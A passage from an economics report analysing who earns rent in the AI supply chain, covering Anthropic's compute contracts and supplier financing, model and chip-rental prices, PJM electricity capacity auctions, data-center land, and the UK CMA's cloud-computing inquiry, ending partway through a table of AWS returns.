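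The best figure for Anthropic's computing commitments is the $900.9 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), because it is Anthropic's own and covers every contract. About half falls before 2031 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Only $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, but that is 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its third-quarter pace. If its computing costs came to exactly $70.7 billion, it would need revenue of about $122 billion to keep its ratio of revenue to computing costs at 1.72. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

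The contracts leave most of the risk with Anthropic. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Its own customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, according to Sacra. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it considers possible, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

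If demand fell short, Anthropic would still have to pay for its unused capacity, so it would cut prices to fill it. Competitors with similar contracts would do the same, and customers would gain from the price war. Cloud providers would keep collecting the payments that developers agreed to during the shortage, as long as the developers could pay.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, supply it and compete with it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contracts. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity arrives, and Amazon has capped its stake at 12 percent. AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity and to buy up to $5 billion of its shares.

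Broadcom lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left $1 billion of rent unpaid for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. So some of what Broadcom receives for its chips will be interest on a risky loan.

CoreWeave depends on similar help. Intrator expects most of the money it needs in 2027 to come from customers who pay in advance and from hardware partners such as Nvidia.

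Such deals can make a supplier look more profitable than it is. Suppose a chip maker buys $5 billion of a customer's new shares, and the customer spends the money on its chips. With a gross margin of 75 percent, the chip maker reports $5 billion of revenue and $3.75 billion of gross profit. Overall, it has spent $1.25 billion making chips and received shares in return. The profit is real if the shares hold their value, but if they become worthless, the chip maker has lost the $1.25 billion.

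Ownership stakes also change who gets the rent. A cloud company that owns a tenth of a developer receives a tenth of any profit the developer makes, even if competition keeps the price of cloud computing low. It can afford to charge the developer less for computing because it gets back part of the discount through its shares. Cloud and developer profits are then weaker evidence of which layer is scarce.

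The holders of these stakes don't necessarily control the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A supplier may still have influence through the terms on which it provides computing.

### Accounting profit and economic rent

Accounting rules treat most research spending as an expense of the current quarter, even though an AI developer trains a model to sell it later. Suppose a developer takes in $6 billion, spends $1 billion on serving customers, and spends $4 billion on training its next model. It reports a profit of $1 billion. If the model it sells now cost $2 billion to train, subtracting that amount instead of the $4 billion gives a profit of $3 billion. If the developer stopped training, it would report a profit of $5 billion, but it would soon have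 no competitive model to sell.

Fast growth in training costs makes reported profits too low, and a slowdown in that growth raises them without any change in rent. Barclays estimates that training costs have fallen from 96 percent of developers' revenue in 2024 to about 48 percent in 2026, and expects them to reach 30 percent by 2028. Profits could rise a great deal as a result, but they would be rent only if the revenue from each model exceeded the full cost of developing it, including failed attempts and the return investors require.

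Anthropic's net loss is an even poorer guide. Of the $23.3 billion it lost in the third quarter, $21.9 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing. These notes turn into shares, so when investors expected higher future profits and valued the company more highly, the value of what it owed noteholders also rose, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss.

Employees may also receive part of the rent. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15 percent excludes stock-based pay and the donation charge. Comparing it with the official operating loss suggests that stock-based pay was about $1.1 billion in the quarter. The accounts record this pay as a cost, but any part above what employees would need to stay in the job is a rent on their skills, which would disappear if AI could do their research.

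Nvidia's profits have so far passed every test that can be run on company accounts, but the accounts can't show how long those profits will last. Memory makers lost money only after each boom, and there has been no bad year since the present AI boom began.

Some of the money behind those profits also comes from investors, not from people who use AI. OpenAI spent $21 billion more than it earned in 2025, and CoreWeave buys chips with borrowed money. If investors provided less money, chip sales could fall even as AI use grew. Anthropic depends less on investors, since its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. But that figure excludes chips bought by its suppliers, who are counting on Anthropic to keep paying for them until as late as 2045.

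## Market prices of AI services and computing time

Prices show a change in scarcity sooner than company accounts, which mix old contracts with new ones. The price of getting an AI model to do a given task has fallen enormously since 2023, while the price of renting the chips that run the models rose in 2026.

### The price of a given ability

AI developers charge business customers by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. The price per token is a poor guide to what customers get for their money, because models keep improving and some use many more tokens than others for the same job. Researchers therefore track the lowest price of any model that reaches a chosen score on a test.

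Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, measured model quality with an index that combines eight tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. They took prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account. They found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. The research institute Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed score falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

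The largest of these figures probably overstate the fall for real work. Developers often train small, cheap models to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that such models tend to do better on tests than on other tasks. It suggests a very rough 5- to 10-fold fall a year. In one of its examples, an OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. By December, a newer OpenAI model needed 5 million. The total cost fell to about a third, which implies that the price per token nearly tripled.

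The table compares these estimates with the OECD's index and a figure from *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics). The last column converts each to a yearly rate.

| What the estimate tracks | Period | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model as good as GPT-4 (Demirer and colleagues) | Two years | 1,000-fold | 32-fold |
| GPT-4's level of ability (Toulouse School of Economics) | First 16 months | 10-fold | 6-fold |
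| A score of 27% on FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | April to December 2025 | 3-fold | 5-fold |
| Quality-adjusted prices (OECD) | January 2024 to April 2026 | Nearly 5-fold | 2-fold |

The first row describes a customer who always moves to the cheapest model that is good enough, but most customers don't do this. The average price they paid on OpenRouter hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers moved to better models instead of spending less per token.

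### Why the best models cost more

In the data from Demirer and colleagues, models that score one point higher on the ability index are priced about 4 percent higher, and those that score ten points higher are priced nearly 50 percent higher. Prices also vary widely among a single developer's models. Sacra lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens read, five times the price of its Sonnet 5.5. Prices for the best models sometimes rise over time. In May, Tunguz (2026) found that Google's prices per token were tripling each year and that OpenAI's flagship prices had started to rise again.

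A small difference in ability can justify a large difference in price. Suppose a programming task costs $0.20 with a cheap model that succeeds 90 percent of the time, and $2 with the best model, which succeeds 95 percent of the time. If a failure costs $50 of an engineer's time, the extra 5 percentage points save an average of $2.50 per task, so the customer pays the additional $1.80. If the cheap model improves to 94 percent, the best model saves only $0.50 per task, and the best model's developer has to cut the price or release something better.

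Developers may not have long to earn this premium. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model matched the cybersecurity skills of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If the lag is similar for other skills, the premium is a quasi-rent that lasts about half a year per model, and the developer has to recover training costs from it.

Many customers don't need the best model. In late 2025, 90 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on the index, when the best scored over 0.7. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens read for search engine optimization, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Mistakes in legal work can be expensive, so the expense of mistakes can't fully explain these price differences.

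### How customers respond to prices and new models

Demirer and colleagues measured how demand responds to price by comparing companies that run the same open-weight model. Because the model is the same, when one company changes its price, any change in its usage is probably due to the price. They found that a 1 percent price cut raised a company's usage by about 1.1 percent. A company that cut its price by 10 percent would therefore sell about 12 percent more and earn about 1 percent more revenue.

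Some of those extra sales are taken from competitors that run the same model. If all of these companies cut their prices together, usage would rise by less, and total spending would probably fall in the short run. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts alone are unlikely to increase total spending on AI quickly, but might over several years as firms find more uses for it.

A response of 1.1 percent is surprisingly weak for identical products, and very far from Bertrand competition. If customers never responded more strongly than this, the most profitable price would be

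running cost × 1.11 / (1.11 − 1)

or about ten times the running cost. Customers probably respond more over months than from day to day, and they also care about speed and reliability. But prices for the same open-weight model vary widely, so competition is imperfect even among sellers of an identical model. The estimate also covers only open-weight models, and partly reflects OpenRouter's own software, which can choose the seller for the customer.

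Customers switch models often, but mostly to a newer model from the same developer. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025), an early study, found that new models gain users quickly and level off within weeks, and that many applications use several models. A later study tracked usage of the most popular models for twenty days before and after a major release. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, and rival models lost hardly any usage. When xAI released a cheap coding model that August, it quickly gained a huge share of the market, but usage of other leading models stayed on its earlier trend.

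Twenty days may be too short to see firms switch to another developer, and other events can affect usage during that time. Usage shifted more over a longer period. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. Even so, MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* calls it surprising that old models keep many users when OpenRouter makes switching so easy. Testing a new model may be expensive, or users may have built their applications around the old one.

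Firms on Microsoft's cloud behave similarly. The share that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still did over 90 percent of their work with a single model. They may be testing alternatives, which would make it easier to leave if their supplier raised prices. Suppliers can also lose customers by competing with them. Sacra cites a report that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival contract-review product.

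### What open-weight models do to the premium

Open-weight models cost 87 to 90 percent less than closed models with the same test scores. Their share of usage on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, but returned to 25 percent by December, partly because of xAI's cheap closed model. Customers may value things that tests don't measure, such as support, privacy or a familiar brand. If so, part of the price difference reflects better service rather than market power.

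Companies have found it much easier to enter the cheap end of the market. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for customers in late 2024 and 90 a year later, mostly newcomers offering open-weight models. The number of closed-model developers stayed at ten from April 2025. Closed models usually keep their launch price until a successor replaces them, while sellers of open-weight models change their prices often, usually lowering them.

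The Toulouse School of Economics model predicts that customers who gain little from AI will switch to open models and those who gain a lot will stay with premium ones. In the model, a closed developer's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between. These predictions fit the pattern on OpenRouter reasonably well, though the model can't show how large the middle group is, given its assumptions.

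Open-weight models also give application companies an alternative to buying models from a rival. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Sacra. Cursor has to pay for chips whichever model it uses.

### The price of computing time

Most chip rentals are private contracts, so records of their prices are patchy. Rents were high in 2023, when AI companies could not get enough of Nvidia's H100 chips, and fell as more chips arrived. Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, described prices as stable throughout 2025 (MarketBeat, 2026). By August 2026, they were rising. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), CoreWeave reported record prices for its newest chips and a recovery in rents on older ones, and said its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out".

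Prices rose further in the autumn. Tunguz reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus gives prices of up to $13 per chip-hour for short-term computing. He also quotes Intrator as saying that new four- and five-year CoreWeave contracts sell for $20 million to $25 million a year per megawatt, with some capacity selling for over $40 million.

These prices use different units. According to Tunguz, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws 150 to 180 kilowatts, or about 2.3 kilowatts per chip. The table uses this figure to convert between prices per chip and prices per kilowatt, so the converted prices are approximate, especially for older chips.

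| Capacity | $ million per megawatt per year | $ per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's average across existing capacity | 9 | 2.40 |
| New four- and five-year contracts | 20 to 25 | 5.20 to 6.50 |
| CoreWeave's most expensive capacity | Over 40 | Over 10.50 |
| Anthropic's most expensive short-term computing | About 50 | 13 |

Tunguz calculated the $9 million average, which CoreWeave does not publish, by dividing annualized third-quarter revenue of $14.64 billion by about 1,600 megawatts of active power. Some of that power had only just started to generate revenue, so customers probably paid a higher average price.

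A megawatt of new chips does far more computing than a megawatt of old ones, so computing itself does not necessarily cost more than twice as much now. Higher rents on old chips are better evidence of scarcity because the chip being rented is the same. By Ricardo's reasoning about old machines, these rents suggest a shortage of new chips.

### How AI can get cheaper while chips get more expensive

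The computing cost of a task is a chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tasks the chip completes in an hour. Suppose the rent rises from $2.40 to $6 an hour, but better chips and software raise output from 1,000 to 5,000 tasks an hour. The customer's cost per task then falls by half, from 0.24 to 0.12 cents, while the chip's owner earns two and a half times as much per hour.

This can happen only if people buy many more tasks. If they bought the same number, they would need a fifth as many chips, and chip owners would have to cut rents. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. Customers used so much of the extra capacity that rents on old chips still rose. This is close to the case in the growth models where capacity is the binding limit and its owners gain from better technology. If customers respond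 to price as weakly as the OpenRouter estimate suggests, most of the growth came from new abilities and new customers rather than from price cuts.

Computing is therefore scarcer for now than models of ordinary ability, which are plentiful. But the company that rents out the chips doesn't necessarily keep the economic rent. An earlier entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the main bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This could reflect higher memory prices or more memory in each chip.

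### Is the rent on computing temporary?

Comparing the new price with costs shows roughly how much of it is rent. Epoch AI estimates that a typical data center costs $38 million per megawatt to build and equip, and $0.9 million a year to run. To cover running costs and recover the full $38 million over five years with a 10 percent return, an owner needs about $11 million a year per megawatt. At a 16 percent return, which investors recently demanded on some CoreWeave bonds, the owner needs about $12.5 million.

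A new contract at $20 million to $25 million brings in roughly $8 million to $14 million a year more than it costs, before CoreWeave's overheads. The average of $9 million on existing capacity is below the estimated cost of building more, which helps explain CoreWeave's losses.

The supply of AI computing power is growing quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Nvidia also faces more competition. In the third quarter of 2026, the chips that Broadcom makes with Google and shipped had twice the total computing power of those it shipped in the second.

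Whether this ends the shortage depends on demand. Suppose customers want 1.5 times the available computing at the old price. If supply grows 2.5-fold and demand doubles each year, supply catches up after about 22 months. If demand also grows 2.5-fold, supply never catches up. Chips also need power and buildings before they can run, so growth in chip sales may overstate growth in usable capacity.

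Short contracts cost more per year than long ones, which suggests that customers expect prices to fall. Suppose a one-year contract for computing costs $40 million per megawatt and a five-year contract costs $22.5 million per megawatt a year. Ignoring interest, renting year by year would cost the same in total if the price averaged about $18 million over the last four years. That is less than half the current short-term price but well above the cost of building. I would not read this as a precise forecast, because sellers also charge extra for short rentals to cover the risk that the chips will stand idle afterward.

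Customers paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance for computing in the third quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). This suggests that computing is scarce, though CoreWeave also has reason to ask for advances because it has difficulty borrowing cheaply.

The clearest sign of a quasi-rent would be that the rent on a particular chip kept falling, and prices on new long contracts fell towards $11 million a megawatt, as suppliers added capacity. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX may be an early indicator. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which gives a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 but lets either company leave on 90 days' notice, so they could renegotiate the price down in a glut or up in a shortage. If rents stayed high for years while chip sales kept growing, something other than chips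 would probably be limiting supply, and its owners could earn a lasting scarcity rent.

### How much reaches customers

Customers have probably received most of the gain from AI on work that older models can do. Dozens of companies compete to run open-weight models, and customers can now use a model as capable as GPT-4 for a tiny fraction of GPT-4's original price. On work that needs the best models, developers and chip owners keep more of what customers pay.

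Customers can be better off even when rents rise. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer and its price falls from $4 to $1, while the chip owner's rent on it rises from $0.10 to $0.40. The customer's gain grows by $3, from $6 to $9, while the rent grows by $0.30. Calculating how the gains are actually divided would require knowing what each task is worth to customers, which market prices don't measure.

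Higher rents also don't immediately raise the prices customers pay. Anthropic cut some of its prices in the third quarter of 2026 even as expensive short-term computing lowered its revenue per dollar of compute. It can't absorb rising costs indefinitely, but rivals and open-weight models limit how much it can charge.

Most of the buyers in these studies are businesses. A software company that pays less for AI may cut its own prices or keep the savings, depending on how much competition it faces. A thousandfold fall in the price of GPT-4-level AI therefore does not mean that the prices households pay fall by as much.

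## Electricity auctions and land prices

Chips need electricity, a building and a site, so some of the money customers pay for computing could go to the owners of power plants and land. Their share looks small so far. In Tunguz's breakdown, the electricity for one watt of computing capacity costs $0.80 a year, while customers pay $25 for the applications that run on it. But demand from data centers has already added billions of dollars a year to the income of existing power plants in the eastern United States.

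### Why cheap power plants earn a rent

In a wholesale electricity market, each plant offers power at a price, usually close to its running cost. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand, then pays every accepted plant the highest price it accepted.

| Plant | Running cost per megawatt-hour | Hourly income above running cost, demand of 150 MW | Hourly income above running cost, demand of 220 MW |
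|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | $10 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| New gas | $40 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Old gas | $100 | Idle | $0 |

When demand is 150 megawatts, the operator needs half of the new gas plant, and the price is $40. At 220 megawatts it also needs the old gas plant, and the price for everyone rises to $100. Customers' hourly bill rises from $6,000 to $22,000. Of that $16,000 increase, $4,000 pays for fuel and other running costs. The other $12,000 goes to the owners of the two cheaper plants, whose costs per megawatt-hour have not changed.

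The old gas plant plays the same role as the worst land in use in Ricardo's theory. Some of the nuclear plant's income has to cover its construction cost, but the $12,000 is rent, because both owners were already willing to run their plants at the lower price. The $12,000 is a quasi-rent if somebody can build another efficient gas plant, which would bring the price back down to $40. But at that price the new plant would earn nothing towards its construction cost, so a developer who foresees this won't build it. Some grid operators therefore also pay plants for being available.

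### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM is the largest grid operator in the United States, serving 67 million people in thirteen states and Washington, D.C. In its capacity auctions, plant owners promise to have their plants available during a future year, and some large customers promise to use less power in a shortage. Everyone whose offer PJM accepts gets the same price per megawatt per day, in addition to anything they earn by selling electricity. The prices and totals in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

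| Year of delivery (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Total payments |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | $9.3 billion |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | $3.9 billion |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion |

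The cap comes from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, that set a maximum price of about $325 and a minimum of about $175 (S&P Global, 2025). When PJM simulated the latest auction without these limits, the price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, and total payments rose by $13.3 billion. The cap therefore kept much of the possible rent with customers, although sellers might have made different offers without it.

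PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, reruns each auction without data centers to estimate how much they add to these payments. BTW Media reports the estimates as $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total for the latest auction, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions.

Very little of the extra money bought extra capacity. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites the market monitor's finding that including data centers in the auction for 2026/27 raised payments by 82.1 percent but capacity by only 0.7 percent. Almost every available plant was already in the auction, so the additional demand mainly raised the price of capacity that PJM would have bought anyway. Households pay that higher price too, which is partly why average electricity bills in New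 Jersey rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025.

RTO Insider quotes the monitor's finding that forecast data-center demand alone raised payments in the 2025/26 auction by 115 percent, or about $7.7 billion. Many of those data centers did not exist yet. If some never open, customers will have paid a scarcity price for a shortage that was partly a forecasting error.

The monitor's estimate also depends on taking the auction's rules as given. In *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), the analyst firm SemiAnalysis blames PJM's auction design and errors in its reliability model, which it estimates cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own model of the grid, so it has an interest in finding faults in PJM's. But just before the 2025/26 price jump, PJM did change how it credits plants for reliability, which reduced the capacity existing plants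 could sell. Data centers and the new rules could both have been necessary for such a large increase.

### What the owners of existing plants gained

Three companies sold 29 percent of the capacity in the latest auction. *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, in Power Magazine, gives the amounts they sold and what they will receive. The last column shows what the same capacity would have earned at the 2024/25 price of $28.92.

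| Company | Capacity sold | Capacity income, 2028/29 | At the 2024/25 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 18,875 MW, mostly nuclear | $2.24 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Vistra | 10,924 MW | $1.30 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Talen | 10,180 MW | $1.21 billion | $0.11 billion |

How much of this is rent depends on what it costs to keep a plant open. The monitor calls this the plant's avoidable cost, which is what the owner would save each year by closing it. For an efficient gas plant, it was about $149 per megawatt-day in 2025. At a price of $325, a plant with 1,000 megawatts of credited capacity has about $64 million a year left over, before any profit on the electricity it sells. The owner would keep the plant open without that money, so all of it is economic rent, even if the owner regards it as a return on the construction cost.

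The comparison with 2024/25 exaggerates the change in one respect, because capacity payments at $28.92 covered only a fifth of that plant's avoidable cost. The owner had to earn the rest by selling electricity, and some plants might have closed if the price had stayed so low. Nuclear plants cost more to keep open and depend more on electricity sales, so the $64 million figure doesn't apply to them.

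Sellers in PJM's auction could also have market power. The monitor checks whether PJM could meet its needs without a given seller and the two largest others, and the auction has failed this test almost every time since 2007. PJM therefore requires most existing plants to take part and limits the prices they can ask. In the latest auction, out of roughly 180,000 megawatts, owners failed to offer only about 280 that they should have. This points to scarcity rent or quasi-rent rather than monopoly rent.

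### Why high prices have brought few new plants

New plants and upgrades provided only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts in PJM's latest auction, down from 2,668 two auctions earlier, even though three years of high prices should have encouraged developers to build. PJM ended up about 6,800 megawatts short of its reliability target.

One reason is that a price can be far above what an existing plant needs and still too low to pay for a new one. PJM calculated that an efficient gas plant costing $1,419 per kilowatt to build would need first-year revenue of $813 per megawatt-day, including its earnings from selling electricity. By early 2026, some estimates of the construction cost had reached $3,000 per kilowatt. Each auction also guarantees the price for only one year, but a gas plant takes decades to pay for itself.

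Much of the increase in construction costs comes from gas turbines. Mitsubishi, GE Vernova and Siemens make most of the large ones. According to Lahvis and colleagues, customers worldwide had 110 gigawatts on order at the end of 2025, while factories could make only 60 to 70 gigawatts. Makers now charge fees to reserve a place in the queue and higher prices for early delivery. They are expanding their factories cautiously because earlier booms left them with too much capacity. Their caution prolongs their quasi-rent, much as slower expansion would prolong the quasi-rent of memory chip makers.

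Turbine makers could probably charge even more. New computing contracts bring in roughly $8 million to $14 million a year per megawatt above the cost of supplying them. If a turbine lets a data center open a year early, the extra year is worth at least $8,000 per kilowatt to the data center's owner, more than twice the cost of the entire gas plant. But the owner can pay out that money only once, and chip makers, builders and landowners can all try to take it too.

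Connecting a plant to the grid can take longer than building it. Lahvis and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found new gas projects in PJM waited an average of 7.4 years between applying and getting a connection agreement, while a data center can be running in two or three years. Developers also asked PJM for more time on some projects between 2023 and 2025, citing local or state permitting for 29 percent of them and supply chains for 23 percent.

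Some signs suggest the shortage will ease. PJM has reformed its queue, and 811 projects totaling about 220 gigawatts of capacity applied in the first round. PJM expects peak demand to grow by only about 27 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030. But many of the proposed projects will fail, and solar farms count for much less than their nominal capacity.

Demand may also grow more slowly than PJM expected. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of additional capacity outside the normal auctions, but after utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts said it might need as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026). The monitor and state consumer advocates then asked PJM to delay the auction planned for December until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

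Better rules could prevent data centers from raising everyone else's price. PJM's Independent Market Monitor (2026) proposes that new data centers pay for their own new plants through 15-year contracts instead of competing for existing ones in the main auction. Owners of existing plants would then lose most of the rent that data centers have created. PJM planned instead to cut power during shortages to large customers that hadn't brought new generation, but federal regulators rejected most of that plan in October 2026 (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

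### Land, permits and connections

Developers have paid several million dollars an acre for data-center sites in Loudoun County, northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Average American farmland costs a few thousand dollars an acre. Buyers of data-center sites are also paying for permission to build and for a grid connection, so not all of the difference is rent on land.

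Comparing similar plots would separate the three. Suppose three neighboring plots of 50 acres could each hold a 100-megawatt data center, and they sell for these prices:

| Plot | Price | What the difference pays for |
|---|---|---|
| No permit, no connection | $1 million | Land |
| Permit, but a five-year wait for a connection | $21 million | $20 million for the permit |
| Permit and connection | $200 million | $179 million for the connection |

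If the utility builds enough lines to connect everyone, the third plot's value falls to $21 million. If the county instead stops approving data centers, plots that already have permits become more valuable, while the first plot may never be worth more than farmland. *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, describes an "adverse and worsening climate for local approvals of data centers". Such opposition can reduce the demand for electricity while enriching the people who got their permits early.

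The owner of the third plot collects the rent on the connection only because the utility charged less than the connection was worth. A utility that auctioned scarce connections could collect the $179 million itself and use it to lower other customers' bills.

Even $200 million, or $2 million per megawatt, is small compared with the $38 million per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates it costs to build and equip a data center. The fees that data centers charge their tenants also leave little for land rent. By Tunguz's figures, an operator keeps $1.18 per watt each year after paying for electricity. If the building and its equipment, excluding chips, cost $10 million per megawatt and last twenty years, investors who want a 10 percent return need about $1.17 of that, which leaves about one cent for the site. Operators signing new leases during a shortage may do much better.

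Developers can also build data centers elsewhere, because training doesn't have to happen near users and most answers can travel a few hundred miles without a noticeable delay. PJM expects its fastest growth in demand in a western zone that includes parts of Illinois, Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky, rather than only in Virginia. A Virginia landowner therefore can't charge much more than the extra cost of building somewhere else. But building elsewhere in PJM no longer avoids the high capacity price, because the shortage now covers the whole region.

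### Could electricity or land take most of the gains?

If electricity doubled in price and every company in the chain passed on exactly the extra cost, AI would become only slightly more expensive.

| Service | Price per watt per year | After electricity doubles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing from a neocloud | $9 | $9.80 | 9% |
| Running an AI model | $15 | $15.80 | 5% |
| An AI application | $25 | $25.80 | 3% |

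If the application company raised its price enough to keep a 40 percent gross margin, it would charge $26.33, an increase of 5 percent.

Power companies might still capture much of the gain from AI, although people often use this kind of calculation to argue that they can't. An input that is cheap today can become very expensive if nobody can operate without it. A data-center owner with $8 million a year per megawatt to spare could pay eleven times the present price of electricity and still cover its costs.

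A stronger argument is that the owner could generate its own power for much less than that. Suppose it builds a gas plant at $3,000 per kilowatt, with 50 percent more capacity than it needs in case of breakdowns, and fuel costs $30 per megawatt-hour. Recovering the cost of the plant over twenty years with a 10 percent return takes about $0.53 a year per watt of demand, and fuel adds $0.26. The total of $0.79 is almost the same as Tunguz's price for electricity, even with turbines this expensive. Anyone who could get a turbine and a permit quickly would have no reason to pay several times the present price, so high power prices depend mostly on delays in getting them.

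Electricity could matter more in an economy without labor. Computing now costs about $11 million per megawatt per year, and electricity accounts for around 7 percent of that. If automation cut every other cost by 90 percent, electricity would make up 44 percent of what remained, so doubling its price would raise the total cost by 44 percent. This is the strongest version of Korinek's argument that things nobody can reproduce will gain value. But robots that could build chips so cheaply could presumably build power plants cheaply too, which would leave fuel, sites and permission to build as the scarce inputs.

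| Constraint | How long it could last | Who earns the rent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Years, until factories expand | Turbine makers and existing plants |
| Grid connections | Years, or longer where people oppose new lines | Owners of connected sites and existing plants |
| Permits | Decades, if voters want limits | Owners of approved sites |
| Good rivers and central urban land | Decades or longer | Landowners, or the public where governments tax the rent, as Norway does with hydropower |

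Ordinary land is not yet scarce enough to belong in the table. If a solar farm needs 30 acres to supply an average of one megawatt, then supplying twice the electricity Americans use now, or about a million megawatts, would take 30 million acres, less than 2 percent of the contiguous United States. If demand doubled every year after that, solar farms would cover the whole area in about six years, so land could become the limit in the fastest growth scenarios. If demand grew more slowly, there would be decades to develop better panels and other energy sources that would postpone that limit.

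## Competition inquiries, court cases and contracts

Power and land are scarce for physical reasons or because permits are hard to get. A company can also earn a rent by controlling something less visible, such as the cloud where a customer stores its data or the search box on a phone. Companies rarely publish what this control is worth to them, but competition authorities and courts can force them to hand over the figures.

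Authorities investigate markets where they already suspect market power, often after complaints from competitors, so their findings make market power look more common than it is. If they examine five markets out of a hundred and find high returns in four, they have learned little about the other ninety-five. Their suspicions can also be wrong. In November 2025, a US judge rejected the government's monopoly case against Meta, partly because TikTok had become a strong competitor. Cases also take years, so most of the profit figures from inquiries describe the time before the computing shortage of 2026.

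### Returns in cloud computing

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent 21 months investigating cloud computing and decided in July 2025 that competition was not working well. According to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic computing and storage. Google was third with 5 to 10 percent.

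The CMA tested for rent by comparing return on capital with the cost of capital. *Appendix E* starts from the return investors expect on shares in general, 6.2 to 7.5 percent a year after inflation, adjusts it for how closely Amazon's and Microsoft's shares follow the market, then adds inflation and tax. In the low case, 2 percent inflation raises 6.2 percent to 8.3 percent, and a company taxed at 15 percent must earn 9.8 percent before tax to pay its investors that much. The high case comes to 13.9 percent, so the CMA used a range of 10 to 14 percent for the cost of capital.

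| AWS worldwide | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | $14 billion | $19 billion | $23 billion | $25 billion | $40 billion |
| Return on capital (assets minus estimated short-term liabilities) | 37% | 37% | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| Return on all assets | 28% | 29% | 26% | 23% | 26% |

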